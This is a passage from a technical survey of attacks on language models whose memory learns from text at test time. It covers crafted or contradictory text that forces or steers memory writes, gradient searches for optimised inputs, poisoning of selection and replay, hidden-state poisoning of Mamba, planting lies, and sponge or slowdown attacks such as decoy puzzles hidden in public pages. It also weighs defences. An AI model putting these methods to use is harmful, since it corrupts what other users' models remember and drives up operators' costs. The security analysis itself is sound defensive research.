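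Contradicting earlier text also works, because the formula ignores which prediction was better. If a document says several times that a meeting is in room 12 and a later line says room 14, the earlier text makes "14" less likely than the last 512 tokens alone would, and the formula counts this gap like any other. Mei and colleagues included such cases deliberately, and report that leaving them out made results 3–5% worse. But one line hardly changes an average over 1,024 tokens, so an attacker would have to fill most of the chunk with contradictions.

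After scoring the chunks, GDWM divides a fixed number of gradient steps among them. It gives each chunk at least one step and distributes the rest in proportion to e^U, rounding to whole steps. Because of the exponential, moderate differences in score can produce large differences in the number of steps.

Suppose a document has 16 chunks and a budget of 32 steps, and the crafted chunk scores 4 while the other 15 each score 1. Each chunk is guaranteed one step, which leaves 16 to distribute. The crafted chunk has a weight of e⁴, or about 54.6, and the others have a combined weight of 40.8, so it gets 57% of the remaining steps. That rounds to nine, or ten with its guaranteed step. The crafted chunk therefore gets 31% of the steps with 6.25% of the text, a ratio of 5. The table gives the results for other scores, and for the same rule without the minimum.

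| Score of the crafted chunk | Steps with the minimum | Ratio | Steps without the minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 9 |
| 8 | 17 | 8.5 | 32 | 16 |

A score of 4 means that the distant text makes a typical token about 55 times more or less likely. Repeated random words could easily exceed that, but the attacker also has to include the original words. If the chunk with the original words scores 0 and the chunk with the copy scores 4, the two chunks together get 11 steps and the ratio drops to 2.75.

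Repetition has another weakness as a way to plant content. Each gradient step uses the loss computed from the whole preceding document, and the model can already predict repeated words well from that document, so the loss and gradient are small. Repetition would take gradient steps away from benign chunks while storing little. Contradictions are harder to produce in quantity, but they avoid this problem because the model predicts them badly from the preceding document.

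On honest inputs, GDWM's benefit is larger than PonderTTT's or TLM's. On six long-document tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 38.1 with eight steps allocated by GDWM and 34.0 with eight steps spread evenly. Even spreading needed 32 steps to reach 38.7. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the score GDWM uses to allocate steps, because in the ablation (the experiment that removes one component at a time), the figures for even allocation are identical to those of a separate baseline that also ignores the division into chunks.

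The ablation does show that the guaranteed minimum step helps. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need facts from several places, removing it cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 27.0 to 15.0. Without the minimum, score-based allocation did worse than even allocation, which reached 19.9. MuSiQue documents average 1,749 words, or about two or three chunks, so concentrating steps too heavily can hurt even in a short document that nobody has tampered with.

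Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their rule allocates memory writes by each chunk's relevance to the user's question instead of its surprise. It gives every chunk some weight and caps each chunk's weight at ten times the average. Accuracy on the chat histories was 37.4% with both safeguards, 34.6% without the cap, and 23.0% with neither, ten points below the model with no memory.

The cap limits the size of a single write but not its share of the writing. Suppose one chunk out of 56 gets 90% of the weight. The cap reduces its multiplier from about 50 to 10, but the rule doesn't redistribute the difference to the other chunks, whose multipliers add up to only 5.6. The one chunk still accounts for 64% of the writing, about 36 times an equal share.

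GDWM's minimum also fails when a document has more chunks than there are steps. The longest documents in the experiments have 32 chunks, so under the eight-step setting, the eight highest-scoring chunks get one step each and the other 24 get none. A crafted chunk that makes the top eight has a ratio of 4 and takes a step that an ordinary chunk would have received.

### Choosing what to train on again

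Surprise can also determine which examples a model sees more than once. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) train a model on a series of datasets, which normally makes it forget the earlier ones. To prevent this, they keep a buffer of old examples and mix them into later training. Their rule, SuRe, fills the buffer with the examples that have the highest average surprisal per token. The buffer holds 2% of all the data, with the same number of examples from each dataset. On every other training step, they add 32 examples from the buffer to a batch of 64 new ones.

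This is slower than the other methods because a forced write here is an extra round of training on the attacker's text, rather than a memory update made as the model reads. The effect could last much longer, because the model uses the updated weights for everything it does afterwards.

In the main comparison, the model averaged 72.1% accuracy after 15 datasets with surprising examples in the buffer and 69.1% with a random sample. The gap was much wider in a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, at 68.5% against 50.5%. But the random buffer in the main comparison didn't guarantee each dataset an equal number of places. When Hazard and colleagues gave it the same guarantee as the surprise buffer, the lead shrank to 0.9 points with a buffer of 300 examples and frequent replay, and vanished with the smallest buffer. Random choice also did just as well when the model learned from plain text in five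 academic subjects, with a perplexity of 15.66 against 15.72 for surprise. Both perplexity figures exclude the effect of averaging the weights over time, a second technique that helped a great deal. Hazard and colleagues also acknowledge two earlier studies in which choosing by surprise performed poorly.

SuRe uses only the order of the scores, so a crafted example doesn't need an extreme perplexity. It needs a higher perplexity than the ordinary examples in its own dataset, and random characters would normally have that.

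Suppose a model trains on two datasets of 1,000 examples each, with a buffer that holds 40. An attacker puts 40 crafted examples into the first dataset, and they fill the buffer by the time the model finishes that dataset. During the second dataset, the model draws about 250 examples from the buffer, all of them the attacker's. Crafted examples make up 2% of the data but account for 290 of the 2,250 examples the model trains on, or 13%, which is about 6.4 times their share of the data.

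The first dataset may suffer the larger loss, because none of its legitimate examples get replayed. Hazard and colleagues quote an average accuracy of 4.2% for a model that went through the 15 datasets with no protection against forgetting. Dividing the buffer equally among the datasets limits the damage somewhat. Once the buffer holds all 15, an attacker who controls the selection in one dataset controls only a fifteenth of the places.

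Junk might also be hard to remove from the buffer. Hazard and colleagues tried recalculating an example's surprise whenever the model replayed it, so that other examples could replace the ones it had learned. On non-adversarial data, this lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 71.4%. Recalculating surprise might not remove noise, since a model can only get better at predicting random characters by memorising them, and half a dozen repetitions may not be enough.

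## Optimising inputs to raise gradients or uncertainty

Random characters score high under a rule based on perplexity. A memory like the one in Titans instead scores text by the gradient of its own recall error. Strange text may not raise that gradient, so an attacker would probably have to search for words that do. Researchers have built such searches for other purposes, mainly to test how well training hides private data and to get poisoned examples into a training set.

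### From a higher loss to a larger gradient

These searches grew out of attacks on image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to change an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The attacker computes the input gradient and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

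new image = old image + ε × sign(input gradient)

"Sign" keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. The change to each pixel is tiny, but the effects add up. In a linear classifier with 784 pixels and weights of average size 0.1, moving each pixel by 0.01 shifts the output by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.78. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.25, the method raised one simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

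The method differentiates the loss once to find inputs that raise it, so it would suit an attack on a write rule that scores inputs by their loss. In Titans, Behrouz and colleagues score inputs by the parameter gradient. Computing that gradient already takes one differentiation, so an attacker has to differentiate a second time to raise the score.

The earlier example memory has a single weight of 0, a key of 1 and a value of 1. Its parameter gradient, 2 × key × (weight × key − value), is −2. If the key rises to 1.1, the gradient becomes −2.2 and the write grows by a tenth. The loss stays the same, so the 2014 method would not change the key. Differentiating the parameter gradient with respect to the key gives 4 × weight × key − 2 × value, which is −2 here, so increasing the key makes the gradient more negative and the write larger. Titans scales its keys to length 1, so an attacker cannot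 enlarge its writes this way. Standard software such as PyTorch can do the second differentiation automatically.

### Searching among words

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1%, but can't make such small changes to text because words are discrete. Attacks on text get around this either by treating words as if they were continuous or by trying real words one after another.

Relaxation replaces the word at each position with a blend, say 60% "room" and 40% "door", and the model receives the weighted average of the two words' numerical representations. The attacker can then calculate whether 61% "room" would raise the score. Gumbel-Softmax, a common version, adds random noise to the proportions and sharpens them, so that each blend stays close to a single word while the calculation remains differentiable. At the end the attacker must choose real words, and part of the gain may disappear,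 because a blend can score higher than any of the words in it.

Trying real words avoids that problem, but there are too many sequences to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10²⁸ six-token sequences. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester built a six-token sequence one position at a time, testing 1,000 random candidates at each step and keeping the best. That takes 6,000 trials, but the result isn't guaranteed to be close to the best possible sequence.

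### Canaries with a chosen gradient

The closest detailed method for crafting text by its parameter gradient comes from privacy research. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) concerns federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones, train a shared model on their own data and send a server only the resulting changes to the weights. Those changes can still reveal private data, so the software clips each client's update to a maximum size C and adds random noise to the total.

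Researchers measure how well this works by planting a canary with one client and checking whether an observer can detect it in the noisy total. Earlier canaries were real training samples or made-up sentences. CANIFE instead computes a canary that should be as easy as possible to detect, given the model's current weights.

Call the canary's gradient g and the other clients' updates u₁, u₂ and so on. The search changes the canary to make this sum as small as possible:

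(u₁ · g)² + (u₂ · g)² + … + max(C − size of g, 0)²

The squared products measure how much g overlaps with the other updates, and they are all zero when g is at right angles to every one of them. The last term penalises g only when g is smaller than the clipping constant.

Take a model with three weights, a C of 1, and two other clients with updates (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Canary's gradient | Overlap | Size penalty | Total |
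|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 9 + 3.24 | 0 | 12.24 |

The largest gradient gets the worst total, worse even than an input that changes nothing. This makes sense if the goal is to detect the canary. The other two updates add up to (1.6, 0.8, 0), so an observer who looks along the third axis sees 0 without the canary and 1 with it. Along the first axis, clipping cuts the canary's gradient from 3 to 1, so the observer sees 1.6 without the canary and 2.6 with it. But the other clients change from round to round and could easily produce 2.6 without it.

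Someone trying to force a memory write has different priorities, because without clipping, (3, 0, 0) changes the memory three times as much as (0, 0, 1). The overlap terms may even steer the search in the wrong direction. In a linear memory, two gradients are at right angles whenever their keys are, so a new fact under an unused key already has a total overlap of zero and leaves the existing facts unchanged. A statement that gives the stored key "meeting room" the opposite value has a gradient of size 4 along the same line as the original write. If the original write is clipped to size 1, the overlap is 4² = 16. CANIFE's objective would therefore favour adding a distinctive fact over replacing a stored one.

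*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025), a more recent canary paper, has an objective closer to replacement. It starts from a real training example and looks for an input whose gradient is similar in size but points as nearly as possible in the opposite direction. In a fast-weight memory, such an input would nearly undo one particular write. The method computes the input on a separate reference model with the same architecture and training settings, so it doesn't require access to the audited model at every training step.

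### How well the gradient search worked

Maddock and colleagues tested CANIFE on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and CelebA (celebrity faces), and two text datasets, Sent140 (tweets that a model sorts into positive and negative) and Shakespeare (where the model predicts the next character). They used Gumbel-Softmax for the text.

The search was usually successful and quick. After the tweet model's first 1,000 rounds of training, optimisation reduced the canary's objective by 99% on average. A 2,500-step search on a 2020 laptop's processor took under three minutes for a tweet and about ten minutes for a face. On faces, with a small network and no privacy noise, the observer could detect the presence of a canary with 95% accuracy after 1,000 optimisation steps and nearly 100% after 3,000.

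With the noise switched on, Maddock and colleagues found that ε, the usual measure of privacy loss, was four to five times lower per round than the theoretical limit. This is reassuring for privacy but has little bearing on memory writes, where the designer may add no noise and an attacker doesn't need to detect anything.

Detection also worked badly early in training and improved as the tweet model became more accurate. Swamynathan similarly observed that a pass key doesn't stand out when the fast weights have adapted to very little input, although the two experiments measure different things.

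Maddock and colleagues also tested the effect of gradient size, using faces and a small network. They kept the clipping constant at 1 and optimised the canary for larger and larger gradients. Detection became much less accurate when the target size exceeded about 50. Their explanation is that the search could still produce a large gradient, but only by sacrificing orthogonality, and that at extreme sizes it could achieve neither.

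This result is more encouraging for forced writes than it sounds. The overall objective didn't get much worse until the target gradient size passed about 600. At 600, a canary with a small gradient starts with a size penalty of nearly 600², or 360,000. Even if optimisation removes only 99% of that penalty, the gradient falls at most 60 short of its target. So the search probably reached gradients hundreds of times the clipping constant, and lost only a property that a memory attacker may not need.

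Text may be harder to optimise than images of faces, where the search can adjust every pixel freely. CANIFE's text models were tiny by current standards. The tweet classifier had about 270,000 weights and the Shakespeare model about 820,000. The Shakespeare model had 47 possible outputs, while a modern language model has 100,000 or more. The canary's designer also knew the model's exact weights at the moment of the attack, which the author of a web page usually doesn't.

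### Crafting examples that a model selects

A gate such as PonderTTT's decides which inputs trigger an update, and active learning involves a similar decision. Labelling data by hand is expensive, so the model selects the new examples on which its predictions are least certain, a person labels them, and the model trains on them. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025), Zhi, Wang and colleagues attacked this selection step with a method called ALA.

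One common rule is to pick the examples with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are. If a classifier gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. At 50% each it is 0.69, and with ten equally likely classes it is 2.3.

Zhi and colleagues wanted the final model to assign any image carrying a faint wave pattern, known as the SIG trigger, to a class of their choice. They had to plant images with the pattern in the training data, and they couldn't alter the labels. ALA prepares these images in a few steps:

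1. It ranks the incoming images by entropy and takes the most uncertain ones that really belong to the chosen class.
2. It makes 100 variants of each, with added noise, blur or changes in brightness, and puts the pattern on every variant.
3. It keeps the variant with the highest entropy, removes the pattern, and uses the result as the starting point for the next round.

The main comparison used CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the incoming images poisoned. The model picked 1% of the incoming images in each of ten rounds.

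| Rounds of optimisation | Poisoned images picked in the model's first round | Final attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.8% | 29.7% |
| 5 | 75.4% | 43.6% |
| 10 | 84.6% | 43.8% |
| 15 | 89.4% | 43.7% |

When the model picked images at random, it selected about 1% of the poisoned images in its first round, and the attack's final success rate was 16.4% in the run with 15 rounds of optimisation. Choosing images that were already uncertain therefore accounts for the rise from 1% to 23.8%, and optimisation accounts for the rest.

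In the first round, the model picked 89.4% of the poisoned images, or 0.447% of the pool. It picked 1% of the pool in total, so the attacker supplied about 45% of its new training data with 0.5% of the images, an amplification ratio of 89 out of a possible 100. Without optimisation, the ratio was 24. Over all ten rounds, the ratios fall to 8.9 with optimisation and 2.9 without, because almost all the poisoned images the model picked went in at the start, and later rounds added mostly ordinary images.

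Optimisation nearly quadrupled the share of poisoned images picked in the first round but raised attack success by only about half, and most of that gain came within five rounds of optimisation. Zhi and colleagues estimated the maximum success rate at 46.0% by putting every poisoned image into the first round by hand. The estimate is rough, since a rule that picks the images with the lowest top probability reached 48.2%. With a different trigger, success in one setting stayed near 10% even when every poisoned image went in by hand. Getting poisoned inputs selected therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack will work, and whether memorised text resurfaces in a language model's answers has to be tested separately.

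Zhi and colleagues assume an attacker with the model's weights, but ALA's search, as published, uses only output probabilities, not gradients. It checks these probabilities 1,500 times for each image. A service that reveals token probabilities would give the same kind of feedback to an attacker targeting a perplexity rule.

### What happens after the model learns

Crafting images to raise uncertainty worked only briefly. When the poisoned images were optimised for five rounds, the model left 24.6% of them unpicked in its first round. Over the next nine rounds it picked only 2% of those left over (0.5% of all the poisoned images), whereas random picking would have taken about 9%. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first round of training moved the boundaries between classes, so the new model was no longer uncertain about images optimised for the old one. Fast weights change far more often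 than this classifier did. If their scores are equally sensitive to such changes, an attacker's precisely tuned passage may work only within a short stretch of text.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) gave an attacker full knowledge of a simple two-class model and let it add one crafted example before every query, so the attack could adapt as the model changed. The attacker placed each example exactly on the current decision boundary, at the point where its label was expected to help the model least. A model that always asked for the label of its most uncertain example chose the crafted one every time.

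On artificial data with two measurements per example, the attack lowered accuracy for about 15 queries, and then accuracy recovered. The crafted examples had correct labels, so they could help refine the boundary once it was nearly right. On images of the handwritten digits 5 and 6, with 784 pixels each, the attack delayed learning for much longer. Some of the crafted images looked like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other.

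I wouldn't expect the recovery to carry over to a memory that reads untrusted text.

In active learning, a person supplies the correct label. A fast-weight memory instead takes both the key and the value from the text, so the attacker controls both, and nothing in the process corrects a false association.

As a partial remedy, Miller and colleagues also tested choosing some examples by how much they were expected to improve the model and the rest by uncertainty. The more often the model used expected improvement, up to three times in four, the better it withstood the attack. Without an attack, all the mixtures performed about equally well. Choosing examples at random also resisted the attack, but produced a less accurate model when there was no attack.

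### Whether a crafted input works on another model

Someone without access to a model's weights might craft an input on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this frequently happens with ordinary adversarial images, where the same altered image fools classifiers with different designs or training data.

ALA's images didn't transfer to other models. When Zhi and colleagues tried them on models with a different architecture, or with the same architecture but a different random initialisation, both selection and attack success fell to about the level of random picking. Standard methods for improving transfer, such as optimising against several models at once, made no difference.

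A one-dimensional example suggests why inputs optimised for uncertainty can transfer poorly between models. Suppose model A separates two classes at 0.50 and model B at 0.55. To cause a mistake, an attacker can move an example from 0.2 to 0.9, which is on the wrong side of both boundaries. To maximise model A's uncertainty, the attacker must place the example at 0.50. If model B's probabilities follow a logistic curve with a steepness of 100, model B gives that example less than a 1% chance of being in the upper class, and the entropy is only 0.04 nats. Uncertainty is high only in a narrow range around each model's boundary, and that range is in a slightly different place for each model.

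Surprisal is a broader target, because text can become less probable in almost any direction and never becomes too strange to score highly. Random tokens, the extreme case, score highly on every model. An attacker facing a perplexity-based rule therefore hardly needs to worry about whether an input crafted on one model will work on another.

Meaningful text can transfer between models too. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, found that the perplexity cutoff in TLM let through at least 98% of an attacker's prewritten queries on each of four models, though Hu and colleagues' own tests suggest that it lets through most ordinary questions too. False statements about well-known facts should also surprise any model that knows the facts. Transfer is harder when the text must score highly and still look normal to a filter, because that requires finer tuning, and finely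 tuned inputs are the most likely to depend on a particular model.

Inputs crafted to raise the associative loss in one model may or may not raise it in another. They might transfer because raising this loss, like raising surprisal, doesn't require hitting a narrow target. But each model's slow weights produce their own keys and values, so a word with an unusually large recall error in one model may have an ordinary one in another. The experiments on entropy and perplexity don't establish how often this happens.

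Published weights make the problem easier because an attacker who targets K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, can download the model and doesn't need to transfer inputs from another one. The text would still have to work from a memory state that the attacker can't see, and the staleness of ALA's images suggests that this may be hard.

### How close the experiments come

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that optimises text against a surprise-gated neural memory such as the one in Titans. The closest evidence comes from optimised attacks on another kind of memory and from surprise-based learning on unoptimised false statements.

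Le Mercier and colleagues attacked Mamba, a language model that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. Each token multiplies the old memory by factors between 0 and 1 and adds something new. The factors depend on the token, so an attacker can look for tokens that erase a lot of the memory. If each token in a sequence keeps 30% of the old memory, 0.07% remains after six tokens.

The search compared the memory after a document followed by the crafted sequence with the memory after the crafted sequence alone. If the two are the same, the document has left no trace. In the model's first layer, the best six-token sequence gave the two memories a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. An attack like this requires little knowledge of the starting state, because it works by shrinking whatever was there.

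Le Mercier and colleagues found that the damage also affected answers to true-or-false questions about scientific abstracts, scored so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hand-written phrases, which require no access to the model, cut the average score of an already weak 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model from 0.24 to 0.09. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, stayed close to 1 throughout. Jamba, a much larger hybrid in which seven-eighths of the layers are Mamba layers, withstood the hand-written phrases but collapsed under some of the optimised ones. Kimi K3 might hold up better because about a quarter of its layers use attention, twice Jamba's share, but Jamba's collapse shows that attention layers don't guarantee that a model can recover what its memory has lost.

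Mamba's writes don't depend on surprise, but the attack still matters for Titans because Titans also computes its forgetting and step size from the token. An attacker might be able to displace a stored fact by manipulating forgetting and step size without raising the surprise score.

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) tested the surprise rule using small add-on weights in place of a Titans-style memory. The model read a stream of claims and trained on those with an average surprisal above 1 nat per token. The main comparison used 400 true facts about invented people, 100 legitimate updates to known facts, and 171 lies. About half the lies contradicted facts the model had already learned, and the rest concerned the invented people. A control model trained on the same number of claims from each batch, chosen at random.

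Selecting claims by surprise did not favour the lies overall. They made up 25.5% of the stream and 25.4% of the claims that the surprise-based model trained on, an amplification ratio of 1.0. In the random control, they made up 25.7% of the training claims. However, the stream was unfavourable to an attacker because the honest claims were also mostly new to the model, and therefore surprising. If most of the honest text had been familiar, the rule would have skipped more of it, and the lies would have made up a larger share of the training claims.

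Lies about known facts did better. After training, the surprise-based model preferred 99.5% of them to the truth, against 88.9% for the random control, even though it had trained on 86 fewer claims per run. This fits the pattern in the linear memory, where contradicting a stored fact causes a larger write than adding a new one, although the score here was surprisal, not recall error. Metales and Grabenheinrich got this result with plain false sentences. The attack also worked on the random control, and the surprise rule raised its success rate by about 11 percentage points.

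## Inputs that make the model spend more computation on updates

An attacker who doesn't care what the memory stores can still try to make it use more computation. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the general idea of an input that has an ordinary length but uses as much energy or time as possible. How much such an input can increase a memory's energy use or running time depends on the write rule.

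### Why two inputs of the same length can differ in cost

A model reads text as tokens, and unfamiliar spellings take more tokens. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which has 16 characters and takes four tokens. One typing error raises that to seven, and the string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", also 16 characters long, takes 16.

Output length can vary even more. A translation model generates one token at a time until it produces an end marker, and each step uses the input and all the output so far. Computation therefore grows roughly with the input length times the output length. An input that takes four times as many tokens and leads to ten times as much output requires about 40 times as much computation.

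Some inputs also use more energy on certain chips, though this effect is smaller. Many networks turn negative intermediate values into zeros, and these chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving.

To find expensive text, Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with a pool of random strings, 1,000 in the main tests.
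2. Score each string by its cost. An attacker with the weights can estimate the number of operations, and one without them can time the response or measure the energy.
3. Keep the most expensive tenth.
4. Make new strings by joining the left part of one survivor to the right part of another and changing some words at random, then go back to step 2.

For images, they also used gradients, adjusting the pixels to make the network's intermediate values as large as possible in every layer. They didn't try this on text.

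The results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the energy a graphics processor used, relative to natural text of the same length.

| Task and input length | Random strings | Sponge examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical, 15 | 1.06× | 1.11× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to, 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× |
| English to French translation, 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× |
| English to German translation, 15 | 1.55× | 27.8× |

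Random strings already take more computation than natural text because they break into many tokens. The search made the largest difference in German translation, where it found inputs that led to very long outputs.

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, using only response times and no knowledge of the model behind it. Their 50-character inputs raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The experiments took about 200,000 queries. The attack is much less effective when the attacker can't query the target. Strings tuned on a German translation model raised energy use 2.8 times on a French model, compared with 41 times on the German one.

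On image classifiers, energy use rose by only 1–3%. These networks resize every image to the same dimensions and run the same layers on it, so the attacker can only reduce the number of zeros. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study couldn't reproduce the original image results, and that another found that plain, single-colour images work as sponge examples without any search.

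### Longer answers and longer reasoning

Most newer attacks on language models aim to lengthen the output. Gu, Gao and colleagues review dozens of them. Engorgio, for example, searches for prompts that suppress the end marker, and it made open models' answers 2–13 times longer. LoopLLM makes the model repeat itself, which produced outputs longer than 90% of the permitted length, compared with about 20% for methods that only delay the end marker.

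Some of these attacks need no contact between the attacker and the model. *OverThink* (2025) describes slowdown attacks on models that reason at length before they answer. The attacker hides decoy puzzles in public text, and the model works on them while answering another user's question. According to the survey, the model used as many as 46 times the usual number of reasoning tokens and its answers stayed correct, so the user might notice only the delay and the higher bill. *Chatter Attack* (2026) also includes polluted documents and code repositories in its threat model.

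Many of the increase factors reported for these attacks depend heavily on the operator's settings. *ThinkTrap* (2025), an attack on hosted models, capped outputs at 4,096 tokens in its tests. If a model's usual answer is 400 tokens, no attack under that cap can make it more than about ten times longer. Gu, Gao and colleagues make the general point that when an attack reaches the limit, its factor is close to the limit divided by the normal length.

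A memory gate has a much lower ceiling of the same kind, because it only chooses between a cheap path and an expensive one.

### An attack on a similar gate

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks a gate of this kind in an image system. A small model on a device classifies each picture in about 1.3 milliseconds. If the probabilities of its top two guesses are too close, the device sends the picture to a larger model in the cloud, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. The device sent 46.3% of ordinary pictures to the cloud.

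When the attackers changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, the share of pictures sent to the cloud rose to 99.9%. The cloud model then had 2.16 times as much work, practically the maximum. An attacker who could see only whether a picture went to the cloud, and who tried up to 30 random changes per picture, still reached 88.5%. Text would probably be harder to alter without people noticing.

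A modest increase in work can cause long delays when many people share a machine. In the researchers' simulation, 50 requests arrive each second, of which about 23 normally go to the cloud, which can handle about 36.5. If attackers send half of the requests and all of theirs go to the cloud, it receives 25 requests per second from them and about 11.5 from honest users, which puts it right at capacity. The 99th-percentile response time for honest cloud requests became about ten times longer, although the load had grown by only 59%. With other arrival patterns, it became 2.3 to 12.8 times longer.

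### Three memories under a flood of crafted text

The table compares normal use with the worst case, in which every input is crafted and gets past the gate.

| Method | What it counts | Normal use | Worst case | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | Memory updates per token | 1 | 1 | None |
| PonderTTT | Cost of the memory layer, where a skip costs 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5× |
| TLM, learning as questions arrive | Backward passes for 5,000 questions | 1,514 | 5,000 | 3.3× |

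Titans writes every token to memory, and a larger gradient makes the write larger without changing the amount of computation. Sim makes the same observation about gates that only scale the step size. These gates still need the backward pass that computes the gradient, so they save no computation and leave an attacker no savings to eliminate.

The older sponge methods still work on such a model. A page full of odd spellings has more tokens per character, so it causes more writes. A prompt that makes the answer longer also causes more writes if the model writes its own output to memory. But these methods don't depend on the surprise score, and a service that charges by the token also charges for the extra tokens.

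In PonderTTT, surprise affects how much computation the model uses. A skipped chunk needs one forward pass through the memory layer. An updated chunk needs that pass, a backward pass, and a second forward pass with the new weights. PonderTTT counts each pass as one unit, so the average computation per chunk is 1 + 2 × the share of chunks that trigger updates. At the usual share of 50%, the average is 2 units. An attack that makes every chunk trigger an update could raise it to 3.

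Triggering an update on every chunk is hard to sustain because the gate's threshold rises in response, soon by nearly 5% per chunk. By Sim's formula, after 50 such chunks a crafted chunk needs a loss about 7 times the original threshold to trigger an update, and after 100 chunks about 80 times.

If an attacker can reliably produce chunks with a loss three times the original threshold, about the first 33 all trigger updates. The threshold then rises above their loss, and the gate returns to updating on about half of the chunks. In the long run, the attack adds only about 11 updates, no matter how long it continues. Over 100 chunks, the model makes 61 updates instead of 50, and the average computation per chunk is about 2.2.

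Even those 11 don't increase the operator's total computation, because the gate skips about as many extra chunks of later text while the threshold falls back.

The memory layer is also only part of the model, so slowing it down slows the whole model by less. Gu, Gao and colleagues show that if one stage takes a fraction f of the normal running time and an attack multiplies that stage's time by A, the whole system's running time is multiplied by 1 + f(A − 1). If the memory layer takes 10% of the time, an increase from 2 to 3 multiplies the layer's time by 1.5 and makes the whole model 5% slower.

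Sim couldn't measure even that much. Skipped and updated chunks took almost the same time because the GPU was mostly waiting for data. It ran at 15–34% of its capacity when handling one sequence at a time, which left room for the extra arithmetic. A busy service that processes many sequences together would have less spare capacity, so the difference might reappear there. In Sim's setup, a black-box attacker could not tell from timing which chunks had triggered an update, and so couldn't run the kind of timed search that worked on Azure.

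Skipping updates saves this computation but also makes the model somewhat less accurate. On Python code, the smallest model's average loss per token was 1.716 when it updated on every chunk and 1.977 with the gate. An attacker who forced updates on ordinary code would therefore increase the operator's computation but also improve the model's predictions.

### When the threshold stays fixed

TLM is more exposed because its perplexity cutoff is fixed. Hu and colleagues avoided most backward passes when the model learned as questions arrived, but sending it many inputs of random characters would make it run a backward pass on each one.

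The 3.3-fold increase is in backward passes only, and the model also runs a forward pass on every question to find its perplexity. On the traditional estimate, which Sim quotes, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one. Normal use then takes 5,000 + 2 × 1,514, or about 8,000 units, and the worst case takes 15,000. That is 1.9 times as much, before counting the computation for producing answers. The number of weight updates wouldn't change, because this version applies one update per 100 questions regardless of how many pass the cutoff.

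The worst case also assumes that the attacker sends every question. An attacker who sends a tenth of the questions raises the number of backward passes by about 23%.

A single text might do more damage than that. If it is noisy enough to inflate the Adam divisor, as described earlier, the model would almost stop adapting to the subject, and legitimate questions would stay above the cutoff. When the model trained on all the questions before the test, the cutoff avoided only 4.6% of the backward passes, which suggests that most questions start above it. If so, a noisy text near the beginning could bring back most of the computation that the cutoff would otherwise save, without a flood of inputs.

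Nobody appears to have tested this on TLM, but a related attack exists for ordinary training. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who controls a few training updates can increase the energy a model uses on every later input. When a model's memory learns in use, strangers have a chance to influence its updates after release.

### Fixed and floating budgets

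An operator can limit the damage by fixing the number of updates in advance, as GDWM does for each document. The alternative is to update on every input above a set threshold, without fixing the total.

Suppose 30% of honest chunks are surprising enough to deserve an update, so 100 honest chunks lead to 30 updates. An attacker then replaces ten of the chunks with crafted ones that always score highest. Of the 90 honest chunks left, 27 deserve updates.

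| Budget | Updates on crafted chunks | Updates on honest chunks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 | 10 | 20 of 27 | 30 |
| Floating | 10 | 27 of 27 | 37 |

Under a fixed budget, the crafted inputs add no computation, but the model skips the updates for seven benign chunks. If the budget floats, the model makes all the benign updates, and the operator has to run 23% more updates in total.

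Failures of the fixed budget are harder to notice. Overloading a server raises response times and electricity bills, whereas a skipped update has no visible effect until somebody asks about the missing fact, and even then it looks like ordinary forgetting. For a service that helps people with long documents, a somewhat larger bill is probably better than skipped updates, provided the operator sets an upper limit well above normal use.

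PonderTTT's gate lets the number of updates vary with the input over a few dozen chunks and holds it roughly fixed over hundreds. This protects the operator well from extra computation, but users who share a threshold compete for updates.

Separate budgets for separate users would stop that. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tested similar budgets in the image system, giving each client an allowance of cloud requests that refilled at 0.69 per second. An attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts. In the test, 25 attackers posed as 250 clients, each sending one request to the cloud every ten seconds, far below its allowance.

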